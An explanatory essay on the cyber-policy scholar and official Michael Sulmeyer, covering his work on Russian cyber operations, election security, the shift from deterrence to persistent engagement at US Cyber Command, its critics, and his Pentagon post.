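# Michael Sulmeyer on cyber operations, AI and US national security policy

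## Early career, Harvard and the 2016 paper on Russian cyber operations

Michael Sulmeyer is an American specialist in cyber policy, the branch of security policy that deals with spying, sabotage and defense in computer networks. He has worked on it at the Pentagon, Harvard and the White House, and in 2024 he became the first Assistant Secretary of Defense for Cyber Policy. He now teaches at Georgetown University in Washington. His views carry weight mainly because he has been both an official and a scholar, and few people who publish on cyber operations have seen the plans for them. He argued publicly for particular policies and later held posts where he could pursue some of them, so readers can compare his arguments with his record. He wrote much of his early work with Ben Buchanan, then a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard and later a White House adviser on AI, and readers can't tell from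 their joint papers which ideas were whose.

Sulmeyer holds a bachelor's degree and a law degree from Stanford, a master's in war studies from King's College London, where he was a Marshall Scholar, and a doctorate in politics from Oxford. His doctoral thesis examined the rare cases in which the United States cancels a major weapons program, and it won a Political Studies Association prize in 2012. According to the examiners' remarks in the University of Oxford's *Michael Sulmeyer awarded PSA Walter Bagehot Prize for best dissertation*, the thesis deals with officials and politicians who cancelled a project because they no longer trusted what the military told them about it. Civilian oversight of the military was also the reason Congress gave for creating the post he took in 2024.

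Michael Sulmeyer told the Senate in his *Opening Statement for Michael Sulmeyer* (2024) that his national security career began at the Defense Department under George W. Bush. He worked on arms control and on strategic stability between the United States, Russia and China, spent time at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and then joined the Pentagon's cyber policy team. His last post there, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Dr. Michael Sulmeyer*, was Director for Plans and Operations for Cyber Policy, where he worked with military staffs on ways to counter hostile activity against American networks. He left to run a new research project at Harvard, then became a senior fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. According to Georgetown University's *Michael Sulmeyer*, his later posts include senior adviser to the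 head of US Cyber Command, senior director for cyber policy on the National Security Council staff, principal cyber adviser to the Secretary of the Army, and assistant secretary.

### Espionage, attack and deterrence

A cyber operation is activity in someone else's computer network. It is espionage if the aim is to collect information and an attack if the aim is to disrupt or destroy. Governments treat the two very differently, since nearly all of them spy and few regard spying as an act of war, but the opening steps are much the same. The intruder looks for a vulnerability, a flaw in software, and then needs an exploit, a method of using that flaw to break in. The software's maker can issue a patch, an update that removes the flaw, but it protects only the machines whose owners install it, and many owners take months to do so.

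Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack. A government can try to do this by punishment, threatening a response that would hurt the adversary more than the attack would benefit it, or by denial, making its defenses good enough that an attack looks unlikely to succeed. Nuclear strategy relied mostly on punishment. Sulmeyer has returned most often to the question of how well either approach works in computer networks.

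The National Security Agency and US Cyber Command carry out most of the US government's cyber operations abroad, and outsiders often confuse them. The NSA is an intelligence agency that collects foreign communications and data. Cyber Command is a military command that defends the Defense Department's networks and conducts cyber operations abroad, including attacks. One officer has usually led both. Admiral Michael Rogers, who did so until 2018, told senators in the *Statement of Admiral Michael S. Rogers* (2018) that Cyber Command was about to become a full unified combatant command, the top tier of the American military structure. The two organizations' interests repeatedly conflict, because an attack through a network usually exposes the access that spies were using. Shared leadership makes these conflicts easier to settle.

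### The Harvard project

Robert Belfer and his family gave $15 million to found the Cyber Security Project at Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs. When the center announced Sulmeyer's appointment as the project's director, it said he would research what deterrence can do in cyberspace and how government and companies can work together in a crisis. Much of the job was recruitment, and in his written answers to the Senate, *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Michael Sulmeyer* (2024), he recalled persuading Harvard's administrators to pay cyber researchers more because so few people could do the work.

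The team paid considerable attention to elections. In October 2016, weeks before the presidential vote, Buchanan and Sulmeyer (2016) asked in *Hacking Chads* who might want to interfere with an American election by cyber means and what they could achieve. They distinguished manipulating voters, for instance by leaking stolen documents, from manipulating votes by tampering with machines, voter rolls or counts. They were fairly reassuring about the risk of large-scale vote manipulation, because some 8,000 state and local bodies run American elections on a patchwork of different systems, and with some methods changing 1,000 votes takes 1,000 times the effort of changing one. Creating doubt takes much less effort. An intruder who leaves visible traces in a few counties, or releases a video of a machine changing votes, can give a losing candidate a reason not to concede without altering the result.

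Buchanan and Sulmeyer mostly proposed engineering and administrative remedies: federal designation of election systems as critical infrastructure, a paper record that each voter can check, security audits before the vote and statistical audits after it. Last, they called for a clear American policy on how seriously the country would take interference. They had already explained that such a policy would not be enough, because terrorists, partisans and people with a local grudge might also try to hack an election, and neither prison nor geopolitical consequences would deter all of them. By 2018 Sulmeyer had taken this doubt about deterrence much further. The paper excluded social media campaigns, a gap that is easier to see now because such campaigns were a large part of what Russia did in 2016.

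*Making Democracy Harder to Hack* (Shackelford, Schneier and colleagues, 2017), a law review article that Sulmeyer and Buchanan co-wrote, continued the theme. So did two Belfer Center handbooks, one for political campaigns and one for election officials. Sulmeyer presented the second handbook to a Senate subcommittee in February 2018 (*Testimony of Michael Sulmeyer*, 2018). Its ten steps included a paper vote record, audits, two-factor authentication and backups.

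The project also moved early into AI. The Belfer Center's *Machine Learning for Policymakers* (June 2017), by Buchanan and Taylor Miller, is a primer on the main types of machine learning and their likely effects on warfare, health care and policing. Sulmeyer directed the project that published it but was not an author, so it doesn't show his own opinions. Dugas (2018) reported in *Cyber Security Project Launches Initiative on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* that by the spring of 2018 the project had begun a research program on what AI would mean for cybersecurity and was planning a research agenda on AI in national defense.

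### What Buchanan and Sulmeyer argued about Russia

The project's fullest statement on a single adversary, *Russia and Cyber Operations* (Buchanan and Sulmeyer, 2016), came out in December 2016 as advice to the incoming administration. It begins in October 1996, when intruders entered a computer at the Colorado School of Mines and used it to reach machines at NASA, the Navy, the Air Force and many universities. The thefts continued for years, and investigators, who named the case Moonlight Maze, traced them to Russia. This opening put the events of 2016 in proportion by showing that Russian operators had been inside American networks for two decades.

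Buchanan and Sulmeyer divided what those operators did into two kinds of activity, collecting information and publishing it. In 2014 and 2015 Russian intruders copied documents and messages from the State Department, the Pentagon and the White House. Some of their methods were ingenious. One group made infected computers place dummy calls over satellite phone networks, so that Russian agents with a dish could pick up the signal where network defenders were unlikely to look. The United States also spies through computer networks, and the paper does not object to such spying. Buchanan and Sulmeyer thought the publication of stolen material was new. Intruders quite likely tied to the Russian government stole files from George Soros's Open Society Foundations, doctored some of them and posted them online. In 2016 the Russians passed Democratic Party emails to WikiLeaks and to news organizations.

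The second activity was holding targets at risk, which in cyber operations means gaining access to a system in advance so that it can be disabled later. Armed forces routinely hold targets at risk with ordinary weapons, but a cyber attack takes more preparation for each target. A commander can point a cruise missile at a new target at short notice, because the missile does not depend on the details of the building it will hit. An intruder has to get into one particular network, learn how its equipment is set up, and build something that will have the desired effect on that equipment. A state that wants the option of a cyber attack in wartime must therefore break in during peacetime, possibly years ahead. As a result, foreign code found in a power company's network is hard to interpret, because the intruder may be there to steal or to prepare an attack, which may never come.

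Two cases from 2015 showed Russia using its access. On 8 April intruders disabled much of the network of TV5 Monde, a French television station, including the hardware that encodes video for transmission. Technicians took more than three hours to restore partial broadcasting and more than a day to restore full service. The damage cost about five million euros, and new security cost several million more each year. The intruders had studied the network for months and written code to fit it. They also posed as a "Cyber Caliphate", a plausible disguise a few months after the shootings at the magazine Charlie Hebdo, but investigators eventually traced the operation to Russia. The harm was limited because technicians happened to be on site that day and one of them reacted quickly. The station's director-general said afterwards that it had been a couple of hours from permanent loss.

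The other case was the first publicly reported blackout caused by a cyber operation. On 23 December 2015, intruders manipulated almost sixty circuit breakers and substations in the Ivano-Frankivsk region of western Ukraine, cutting power to more than 230,000 people. They flooded the power company with telephone calls so customers could not get through, and disabled its backup generators, which left the technicians without power too. The outage lasted only six hours because Ukrainian engineers could still work the equipment by hand, which their counterparts at some American utilities could not have done. Here too the intruders had spent months on reconnaissance, and the analysts who investigated the attack rated that patience above the intruders' tools or expertise.

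Both cases fit the claim about long preparation, but the claim covers only attacks designed for one target. In 2017 the Russian program NotPetya spread by itself from Ukrainian companies to firms around the world. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, a 2026 podcast conversation with Sulmeyer, Buchanan put the damage at more than $10 billion, probably the most of any destructive cyberattack. The attackers didn't have to study each victim. An attacker who uses such a program gives up control over whom it hits, which matters a great deal to a commander but less to someone who only wants to cause harm. Buchanan also recalled a second Ukrainian blackout, which came a year after the first and lasted about an hour. In that attack, Russian operators tried to automate what they had previously done by hand.

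### Defense, detection, deterrence

Buchanan and Sulmeyer grouped their recommendations under three headings. Defense meant improving basic security by checking software for flaws, patching it promptly, and replacing old systems that were not designed with security in mind. If routine intrusions failed more often, defenders would have more time for the sophisticated ones. For detection, they assumed that some intruders would still get in. They wanted networks in which defenders can see what is going on, faster declassification of intelligence so that companies could use it, and a joint public and private search for adversaries already inside American infrastructure. The search follows from their analysis, because if an attack takes months of quiet presence in a network, finding and evicting the intruder during that time prevents it.

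They understood deterrence as punishment, and argued that the United States should make clear what it would not accept and punish those who did it, though not necessarily by cyber means. The Justice Department had already indicted Chinese and Iranian operators, and a 2015 executive order allowed sanctions for conduct in cyberspace. The paper also suggested cyber operations against vulnerabilities particular to Russia, such as manipulating SORM, the system the Russian state uses to monitor its own population's internet and telephone traffic. It said this option could be very punishing and warned against taking it lightly.

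The suggestion is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. American operators could interfere with SORM on demand only if they were already inside it, which would take months of preparation, as the Russian attack on the Ukrainian grid did. A threat deters only if the other side knows about it, but if the Russian government knew about this one, it would look for the intruders. Unlike a missile, network access may become unusable once its owner announces it. Washington could keep the target secret and make a vaguer threat, but that would be easier to disbelieve.

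In February 2017, Sulmeyer moderated a discussion that Russia Matters summarized in *Russian Cyber Operations*. The journalist David Sanger said the Obama administration had reacted so slowly to the election hacks because officials feared that sanctions in October would provoke Russia into tampering with election systems on election day. Fiona Hill, a specialist on Russia, urged great care over any proportionate response, because Moscow already believed that Washington was trying to bring down Russian institutions and would have seen an attack on the Kremlin's surveillance system as proof.

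Buchanan and Sulmeyer nonetheless judged the Russian threat "significant but hardly catastrophic" and thought careful policy and investment could keep it manageable. They advised the new administration against rushing into fresh initiatives.

### The war in Ukraine as a test

The paper left open whether Russia could combine sophisticated cyberattacks with a military campaign. Neither of the 2015 attacks had accompanied a battle plan. Cyberattacks had been coordinated to some extent with the fighting in the 2008 war with Georgia, though the army may not have carried them out. Buchanan and Sulmeyer saw reason to doubt that Russia could combine the two, because different agencies usually ran them, under separate commands and sometimes with competing interests.

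Hours before Russian ground forces began the full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russian operators disrupted the satellite network of the American company Viasat. This looked like the combination of cyber and conventional attack that the paper had treated as uncertain. More than 30,000 internet connections across Europe went down for a time, and 5,000 wind turbines were affected. But a senior Ukrainian cyber official, Viktor Zhora, said the attack had no significant impact in Ukraine. Sulmeyer took a similar view in the 2026 conversation on ChinaTalk, where he called Viasat the opening shot of the conflict, in a sense, and said that "it wasn't really exploited and leveraged." He also warned against confusing cyberattacks with electronic warfare, the jamming and interception of radio signals, which has had important effects on the battlefield.

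Figures from the first months of the war support the same conclusion. *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War*, a study from CSIS, the think tank where Sulmeyer had once spent time, covers 47 publicly attributed Russian incidents between late November 2021 and early May 2022. Documented intrusions rose by 75 percent from the prewar period, while their average severity fell. Disruption accounted for 57.4 percent of the incidents and espionage for 21.3 percent. Only four of the 47, or 8.5 percent, targeted military bodies, compared with 11 percent from 2000 to 2020. The researchers concluded that Russia had struggled to integrate cyber operations with conventional ones.

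The military share calls for some caution. Eleven percent of the 28 earlier Russian operations is about three incidents, so the comparison is between three and four, and numbers that small could easily hide a real change. Armies are also unlikely to publicize intrusions into their own systems. A count by type of victim can also miss the purpose of an attack. Viasat is a private company, but the researchers list the attack on it among Russia's efforts to disrupt Ukrainian command and control. Two NATO analysts, David Cattler and Daniel Black, read the early evidence differently from the researchers and described cyber operations as Russia's biggest military success of the war to that point. The CSIS researchers mention at least one case in which Russia coordinated data-erasing software with cruise missile strikes on data centers. Ukraine had spread its data across foreign companies' cloud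 servers, and its digital services survived.

The reasons for so little integration are less clear. One explanation is that the Ukrainians defended well, with years of practice and help from Microsoft, Amazon and allied governments. Another is that Russia kept its best tools for a possible war with the West. A third is that missiles were sufficient. The third explanation fits the 2016 paper rather well, although Buchanan and Sulmeyer did not draw that conclusion themselves. If every serious cyberattack takes months of work on one target, an army can use up its prepared attacks in the first days of a war, after which bombing a substation is quicker than hacking into one. On that reading, Russia did not follow the Viasat attack with a similar one because it had not prepared one in time.

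The CSIS data end in May 2022, before Russia's long missile campaign against the Ukrainian power grid, so they cannot show whether coordination improved later. Sulmeyer's remark covers more of the war, but he cautioned that he had been out of government for a while. He assumed that Russia and Ukraine were still breaking into each other's networks on a large scale, mostly without trying to destroy anything.

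## The case for disrupting hackers instead of deterring them, 2018 to 2020

In 2016 Buchanan and Sulmeyer recommended deterrence against Russia, along with defense and detection, but within a year Sulmeyer had begun to doubt deterrence. In *Which Cyberattacks Should the United States Deter*, which he wrote alone for the Council on Foreign Relations in mid-2017, he called reliance on it a "lousy policy prescription" because nobody can know whether it is working. He accepted the theory, which he thought applied to raising children and training dogs as much as to nuclear weapons, but doubted that it suited cyber threats. Americans did not agree on which intrusions had to stop, so foreign hackers could not know what was off limits. Few people would have guessed beforehand that the loudest American condemnation until then would follow an attack on a film studio, Sony Pictures.

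He had not yet given up on deterrence. He wrote that if the Trump administration wanted to try it, the administration would have to show that it was willing to impose real consequences. He offered modest alternatives, including more openness about American capabilities, better coordinated defense on the British model, and readiness to recover from successful attacks, but he did not propose going after the hackers themselves.

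Sulmeyer discussed deterrence in an undated interview with Levi Maxey of the Cipher Brief, a national security news site. The interview probably dates from 2017 or early 2018, since he spoke of the March 2016 indictment of Iranian hackers as two years old. He preferred to compare cyber deterrence with deterring crime, which governments hope to reduce but don't expect to end. He said deterrence could be only one part of a package. He also said a warning sent through a network tends to get lost, because the person reading the log file at the other end has to notice it, interpret it correctly and pass it up to a decision-maker, who has to interpret it the same way.

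### The 2018 article

By March 2018 Sulmeyer wanted a different policy. He made three objections to deterrence in his *Foreign Affairs* article *Why the U.S. Should Switch from Cyber-Deterrence to Playing Cyber-Offense*. One was that the United States has more to lose than its adversaries in cyberspace, because it has gone further in connecting its society and infrastructure, often without securing them. In the Cold War, by contrast, each superpower was vulnerable to the other's missiles.

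Another objection was that foreign leaders are hard to persuade. To punish them effectively, Washington would have to work out what they care about, perhaps money or reputation, and threaten it credibly. Soviet leaders had misread American signals so badly in 1983 that they mistook a NATO exercise, Able Archer, for the prelude to a war. Sulmeyer also cited Admiral Rogers of Cyber Command, who had told Congress that the Russians had not faced consequences severe enough to change their behavior.

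The last objection repeated his point from 2017. If no attack comes, the threat may have worked, or an attack may have failed for some other reason. He did not want national policy to depend on a strategy whose success nobody could evaluate.

The objection about exposure is strongest against answering hacking with hacking, because a government's own vulnerability to hacking matters less when it responds with sanctions or prosecutions. Rogers's remark could also be read the opposite way, to mean that Washington had punished Russia too little. James Miller, a former under secretary of defense who had co-chaired a Pentagon advisory study of cyber deterrence, took roughly that view in another interview with Maxey. He wanted to change adversaries' decisions by responding to every attack, with plans tailored to the leaders of Russia, China, Iran and North Korea.

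Sulmeyer wanted to take away hackers' means of attack rather than try to change their decisions. "It is time to target capabilities, not calculations," he wrote. In the mildest of his measures, an American official would phone a cloud or internet provider that was willing to help and ask it to throw a hacker off its service. The hacker would rebuild, but people who rebuild in a hurry make mistakes, which make them easier to watch and to disrupt again. If such measures failed and the defense of the nation was at stake, American operators could erase hackers' computers at scale, disable their accounts and stolen credentials, and cut off services they use to break into innocent people's systems. Hackers often reuse machines and accounts, so each loss would affect several operations.

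He also argued that indictments and sanctions were worth continuing because they indirectly degrade an attacker's abilities, not because they deter. This is hard to reconcile with what he told Maxey about China, which had reduced its theft of American companies' secrets around the time of a 2015 agreement between Presidents Obama and Xi. To the extent that American policy contributed, he credited the earlier indictment of five Chinese army officers. Indicting officers who stay in China takes away few of their capabilities, so if the indictment changed Chinese behavior, it probably did so by changing somebody's calculations, which is how deterrence works.

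The article also discusses defense. Sulmeyer thought people already knew how to secure their accounts and connections, and the hard part was getting everyone to do it. He wanted the government to work with large technology companies to encrypt website connections for everyone and get more people to log in with physical security keys. Companies would make the safer setting the default and let customers opt out.

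He said much less about retaliation. He asked officials to consider international law and relations with allies, but if the United States really is the more exposed side, a campaign to erase computers in Russia or China invites retaliation where the United States is weakest.

### Whether disruption is easier to measure

Sulmeyer's complaint that nobody can evaluate deterrence applies in part to his own proposal. Operators who wipe a server can see that it is gone, and often how long its owners take to return, so they learn more than a government does from issuing a threat. But his larger goal was to stop adversaries from hacking the United States, and success at that is also hard to evaluate. If detected attacks fall, the hackers may have lost their tools, lost interest, or switched to tools that nobody has detected.

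Jason Healey (2024), in *Measuring Policy Effectiveness of Cyber Deterrence and Defensibility*, thought deterrence was easier to measure than Sulmeyer did. Healey, a researcher at Columbia University who helped found the first American military cyber command in 1998, pointed out that nuclear deterrence can be tracked only through the absence of one event, whereas states hack each other all the time, so analysts can track the frequency and severity of their attacks over time. He would track state attacks separately from cybercrime, because better software security should mostly reduce crime, while successful deterrence should reduce attacks by the states it is aimed at.

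Healey's example was a steep fall in intrusions from China, which the security company FireEye recorded and American officials later confirmed. The activity eventually returned to its normal level. Healey gave diplomacy much of the credit for the fall, while Sulmeyer had pointed to the indictment and to Beijing's own wish to control its hackers more tightly. They could agree that the fall was real and still disagree about its cause, and Healey accepted that trend lines alone cannot show causes. His method only partly answers Sulmeyer's objection, and the rest of the objection also counts against disruption.

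### At Cyber Command: the 2020 article

Sulmeyer later advised General Paul Nakasone, who led both Cyber Command and the NSA. Their August 2020 article in Foreign Affairs, *How to Compete in Cyberspace*, set out the command's official position (Nakasone and Sulmeyer, 2020). "We" in the article usually means Cyber Command, and a sentence beginning "My goal has been" is evidently Nakasone's, so not every line can be taken as Sulmeyer's personal opinion.

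They defended both defend forward, the Pentagon's policy of countering threats outside American military networks before they arrive, and persistent engagement, Cyber Command's way of carrying it out by contesting adversaries continually instead of waiting for a crisis. According to DefenseScoop's *A look back at US Cyber Command's transformational years under Gen. Nakasone* (2023), Nakasone first hinted at both in July 2018 and the Pentagon made them official that September. Sulmeyer's article had come out in March, but the earlier date does not show that he originated the policy. Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, associate the underlying theory with three other scholars, Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett.

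Nakasone and Sulmeyer described how Cyber Command's approach had changed with experience. An intrusion into the Pentagon's classified and unclassified networks in 2008 led to the creation of Cyber Command two years later, and at first the command concentrated on keeping intruders out. Attacks grew more frequent and severe anyway. The command sent 68 teams to hunt for hostile software inside the military's own networks, and began to treat every machine and connection there as potentially hostile. They argued that it still had to operate abroad. Until Congress clarified the law in 2018, the command had mostly used its work abroad to prepare for future contingencies, while adversaries did their damage through repeated intrusions too small to start a war. Since a single operation rarely defeats anyone, American forces would have to keep competing. Repeated operations also address the obvious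 weakness of the 2018 proposal, that a hacker who loses a server can get another.

Their main example was a hunt forward mission, in which a Cyber Command team searches a partner country's networks at that country's invitation. In October 2019 a team went to Montenegro to look for signs that hackers had entered government systems. Russia had increasingly harassed the country since it joined NATO in 2017. After such a mission, the command discloses the malware it has found, and antivirus companies update their products to recognize it. Nakasone and Sulmeyer described the combined effect of these missions as the "mass inoculation of millions of systems". Disclosure disrupts hackers without attacking anyone's computer, because their malware loses much of its value wherever defenders install the update.

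They also claimed success in the 2018 midterm elections. The Russia Small Group, a joint NSA and Cyber Command task force, passed signs of possible intrusions to the Department of Homeland Security, which strengthened election systems, and gave the FBI information about foreign trolls on social media. Other teams went abroad on hunt forward missions. These and other efforts, they wrote, disrupted a concerted attempt to undermine the vote. They offered a more visible result against the Islamic State, which had once published magazines in several languages and now struggled to publish in anything but Arabic. However, the coalition's armies had taken the group's territory in the same period, so the cyber campaign's share in that result is hard to judge.

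In its 2018 vision statement, Cyber Command had promised to influence adversaries' calculations and deter aggression. Joshua Rovner (2020), in *More Aggressive and Less Ambitious*, an essay for War on the Rocks, noted that the new article never uses the word "deterrence". Rovner, a political scientist who had been a scholar in residence at Cyber Command and the NSA, approved of the change because he thought cyberspace was poorly suited to coercion. On this point the article is closer to Sulmeyer's writing at Harvard than to the command's 2018 statement, although nothing in it shows whose idea it was to omit the word.

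The break with deterrence was not complete. Nakasone and Sulmeyer still wrote of operations that "impose costs", and the Atlantic Council's *Preparing the next phase of US cyber strategy* (2022) describes defend forward as partly an effort to wear adversaries down until they change their strategic calculus and give up future campaigns.

### The critics

Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen had criticized the 2018 strategy in a January 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They examined 272 documented cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 and found that only 11, or 4 percent, had produced even a temporary political concession. In all 11, the attacking government had also used other means, such as negotiations, sanctions or military threats.

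The figure is a problem for the view, set out in the command's vision statement, that cyber operations will coerce adversaries, but it matters less to Sulmeyer's argument. If American operators wipe a hacking group's servers and Moscow concedes nothing, the operation fails the Cato test but may still pass Sulmeyer's, because it may have reduced the group's ability to attack. Valeriano and Jensen did not measure that effect.

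Valeriano and Jensen's warning about escalation is harder to answer. Rival states had mostly shown restraint. Of the 272 operations, 89 drew a cyber response within a year, and 54 of those responses were minor. Valeriano and Jensen believed that a more aggressive American policy could end this restraint because a government that finds an intruder cannot easily tell spying from preparation for an attack, as Buchanan and Sulmeyer had noted in 2016. Valeriano and Jensen also quoted Buchanan's point that a state sees its own intrusions as defensive, but potential adversaries are unlikely to agree.

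Nakasone and Sulmeyer replied that the command plans for the risk of escalation and keeps the effects of its operations narrow. They added that inaction has risks too, since Chinese espionage and North Korean theft would continue, so "the question is how, not whether, to act". Miller had used almost the same words to defend deterrence. The reply shows that restraint has drawbacks, but it does not show that the risk of escalation is small, an assumption that an article in Lawfare called the linchpin of persistent engagement as an alternative to restraint.

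James Lewis sided with the command on escalation. In CSIS's *Can We Compete in Cyberspace*, a 2020 response to the article, he pointed out that three decades of cyber operations had produced no case of escalation, and complained that fear of it had become an excuse for doing nothing. But nearly all of those decades came before defend forward, and Valeriano and Jensen worried that the new policy would change the pattern.

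Lewis's own objection was about foreign policy. He thought persistent engagement was "exactly right" as a cyber concept, but called Cyber Command a star player on a weak team. He argued that the contest with China and Russia was mainly over political ideas and technological leadership, and that no administration had said what outcome it wanted. The United States might want to force its rivals to negotiate, or to punish them until they behaved better, and each aim would call for different operations. Nakasone and Sulmeyer had conceded part of this, writing that cyber operations complement diplomacy and sanctions but cannot replace them. Lewis accepted that a general could not supply the missing strategy. He also saw no drop in hostile activity after the American operations against the Islamic State and the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company known for its social media trolls.

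Rovner's doubts were about operating in other people's networks. Allies might not want their systems to become a place where larger powers fight, and companies that sell abroad have good reason not to look like partners of the US military. Nakasone and Sulmeyer answered that partner governments invite the hunt forward teams and companies decide for themselves whether to cooperate. That consent covers hunting and sharing information, but not an American operation against a hostile server in a friendly country whose government has not agreed to it. Such a case could easily arise under Sulmeyer's 2018 proposal, because hackers often work through innocent people's machines. Rovner advised the command to hold back when allies objected, even if that meant giving up important operations.

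He was also unconvinced by the claim about the midterms, because outsiders did not know what Russia had planned in 2018 or how hard it had tried, and so could not tell how much the command had prevented. Nakasone and Sulmeyer had also not said how they would judge whether persistent engagement was working, though the NSA could collect intelligence on how adversaries reacted.

David Kris (2020) was the most sympathetic of these readers. His Lawfare commentary borrowed the article's title, *How to Compete in Cyberspace*. Kris, a former assistant attorney general for national security, advised readers to go slowly over the four sentences on the Russia Small Group, which he found very carefully worded. He supported closer ties with technology companies but thought the government was not doing well at building them, while authoritarian rivals worked almost seamlessly with semi-private hackers.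 He mainly wanted more disclosure, arguing that the NSA needed public trust and could earn it by describing more of its successes, even if openness also exposed mistakes. Sulmeyer had made a similar point in 2017, when he complained that officials spoke of dropping "cyber bombs" on the Islamic State without describing any of the effects.

### Results since 2018

General Joshua Rudd, in *Opening statement*, told the Senate in April 2026 that Cyber Command's teams had deployed on hunt forward missions more than a hundred times in recent years, to over 30 countries, and more than two dozen times in 2025. Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026) gives the total for missions of all kinds. These counts don't measure what adversaries can no longer do. A rising count could mean that the approach works, or that there is more hostile activity to pursue.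 In 2020 Major General John Morrison, the command's departing chief of staff, said it looked at outcomes and not metrics, but the test HSToday quoted him as giving, "have we enabled the collective defense of the nation", would be difficult to fail.

Healey and Snyder find no obvious reduction in hostile state activity after eight years of persistent engagement. They write that defenders have made attacks more difficult, but the consequences keep getting worse. They compare the command's tactical successes to covering fire, which keeps an enemy's head down only while the shooting continues. They do not give a count of incidents, and attacks might have grown faster without the American operations. In an earlier paper, *Rough and Ready Frameworks to Measure Persistent Engagement and Deterrence* (2019), Healey accepted that a conclusive verdict was impossible and that rough trends could only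 suggest an effect.

Officials' reports about China fit the pessimistic reading. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes the command's acting head in 2025 on China's "persistent access" to critical American infrastructure, which puts it in position to attack in a crisis. China is holding targets at risk, as the 2016 paper described Russia doing, and seven years of defending forward had not ended this. Deterrence has no clearly better record. RUSI's *Rethinking cyber deterrence in a multipolar world*, a British study from 2025, finds it unclear whether deterrence measures have meaningfully reduced attacks on critical infrastructure. Persistent engagement still has defenders. In *Forward Persistence in Great Power Cyber Competition*, Thomas Lynch (2024) considers military campaigns necessary for now but would eventually hand the work to civilian agencies.

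The evidence on escalation is thinner. Healey and Snyder expect repeated operations to lead to spirals of escalation, because each side considers its own moves acceptable and the other's treacherous. They cite the American intelligence finding that Putin interfered in the 2016 election partly because he blamed Washington for the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore financial records, and for the Olympic doping scandal. This example shows how badly a rival can misread events, but it predates persistent engagement, and they identify no later crisis that the doctrine caused.

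Healey and Snyder think the danger depends on what the competitors want. Rivals who seek limited advantages can each decide that escalation isn't worth it, while rivals who seek supremacy will take larger risks to avoid submitting. Healey and Snyder see American leaders moving toward supremacy as a goal. They quote the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber, whose office Sulmeyer was the first to hold, as saying that the United States "must dominate the cyber domain". One stated purpose of that dominance is to deter adversaries, the aim Sulmeyer had wanted to drop in 2018.

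## In government, 2021 to 2025: the White House, the Army and the Pentagon

Sulmeyer returned to government in 2019, when he joined Cyber Command, and stayed until the Biden administration ended in January 2025. His first post under President Biden, and the least documented, was senior director for cyber policy at the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defense policy for the White House. He also had the title of special assistant to the president. He held the job before moving to the Army in March 2022, but his official biographies don't give dates or describe what he did. He left it out when he described his career to the Senate in July 2024, though Senator Mike Rounds mentioned it when introducing him, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing transcript, *To Consider the Nominations of* (2024). Rounds also listed a "Rapid Vulnerability Review" that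 Sulmeyer had directed for the deputy secretary of defense, again without details. None of these accounts connects him with a particular White House decision, so there is little basis for crediting him with the administration's cyber policies.

His Army years are better documented. As principal cyber adviser to the Secretary of the Army, a job Congress created, he advised on readiness, capabilities and strategy. He oversaw the Army's red teams, which attack its own systems to find weaknesses. According to Stanford Law School's *Navigating the Digital Battlefield with Michael Sulmeyer*, he also led the Army's work on securing operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and generators. Rounds credited him with improving the readiness of students at the Army's cyber schools, though Rounds was introducing him as a nominee and had little reason to be critical.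 Sulmeyer told the committee that, because companies paid more, the Army had more trouble keeping cyber personnel than recruiting them. He said cyber was one of the hardest fields for West Point graduates to get into.

### Why Congress created the post

Congress created the post of assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2023. Before that, the defense secretary's principal cyber adviser was a senior official who also held another job. The Army, Navy and Air Force each have a civilian secretary who supervises the service and argues for its people and its budget. Cyber Command takes its people from the services and had no such secretary, although Congress was giving it powers that usually belong to a service, including authority to buy its own equipment and control over more than $2 billion of spending.

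Congress had faced the same problem with Special Operations Command, which also draws its troops from every service. An assistant secretary oversees that command and speaks for it inside the Pentagon. Senator Jack Reed, the committee's chairman, told Sulmeyer that the cyber post should mirror this arrangement and provide "service secretary like functions". He wanted the office to support Cyber Command's growth and keep it under strong civilian control. These duties can conflict, because an official who campaigns for a command's budget has less reason to scrutinize its spending.

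The Pentagon took a long time to fill its cyber policy post. Demarest (2023), in *Pentagon cyber policy post may stay unfilled during review*, reported that Representative Mike Gallagher was disappointed and expected the Senate to confirm a nominee quickly. A year later, Demarest (2024) reported Sulmeyer's nomination in *Biden picks Army’s Sulmeyer for Pentagon cyber policy post*. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved him by voice vote in late July, according to The Record's *Inaugural Pentagon cyber policy chief nominee sails through Armed Services Committee* (2024), and the full Senate confirmed him that summer.

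### His answers to the Senate

Before his hearing on July 11, 2024, Sulmeyer answered 78 written questions. A nominee speaks for the administration that chose him, and some of the wording was evidently the department's. He wrote, for instance, that AI could improve vulnerability research and "access development", the work of finding ways into a target's systems, and could increase the speed and scale of many parts of a cyber operation. In 2025 his successor, President Trump's nominee Katherine Sutton, gave the same answer in almost the same words in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Katherine Sutton*. The passage is therefore better evidence of what the Pentagon thought about AI than of what Sulmeyer thought. It goes further than his promise elsewhere in the document to explore how AI could help, because access development is mostly a task for attackers and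 spies.

At the hearing he spoke less formally about AI, describing the growing automation of Russia's attacks on the Ukrainian grid as a step toward AI in cyber warfare. When Senator Jacky Rosen asked how he would balance the opportunities of AI against its ethical use, he said he would keep a human in the loop. He argued that the United States could use AI to give its people more power because, unlike its adversaries, it trusted even junior personnel. He offered no evidence for his claim about the adversaries. He also did not say how closely a person can supervise an operation when much of the benefit of AI is its speed.

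Most of the questions about his own plans concerned force generation, or how the armed services recruit, train and supply people for cyber units. The committee wrote that Cyber Command's teams had a chronic shortage of highly skilled operators in critical roles, and that this had become the main argument for a separate cyber service. It asked whether the Pentagon should keep the special operations model or start again. Sulmeyer neither endorsed nor ruled out a separate service. He said he didn't want to preempt a study that was already under way. He thought the department should consider a range of options, including extending parts of the special operations model, and choose whichever would produce "excellence and mastery in the force".

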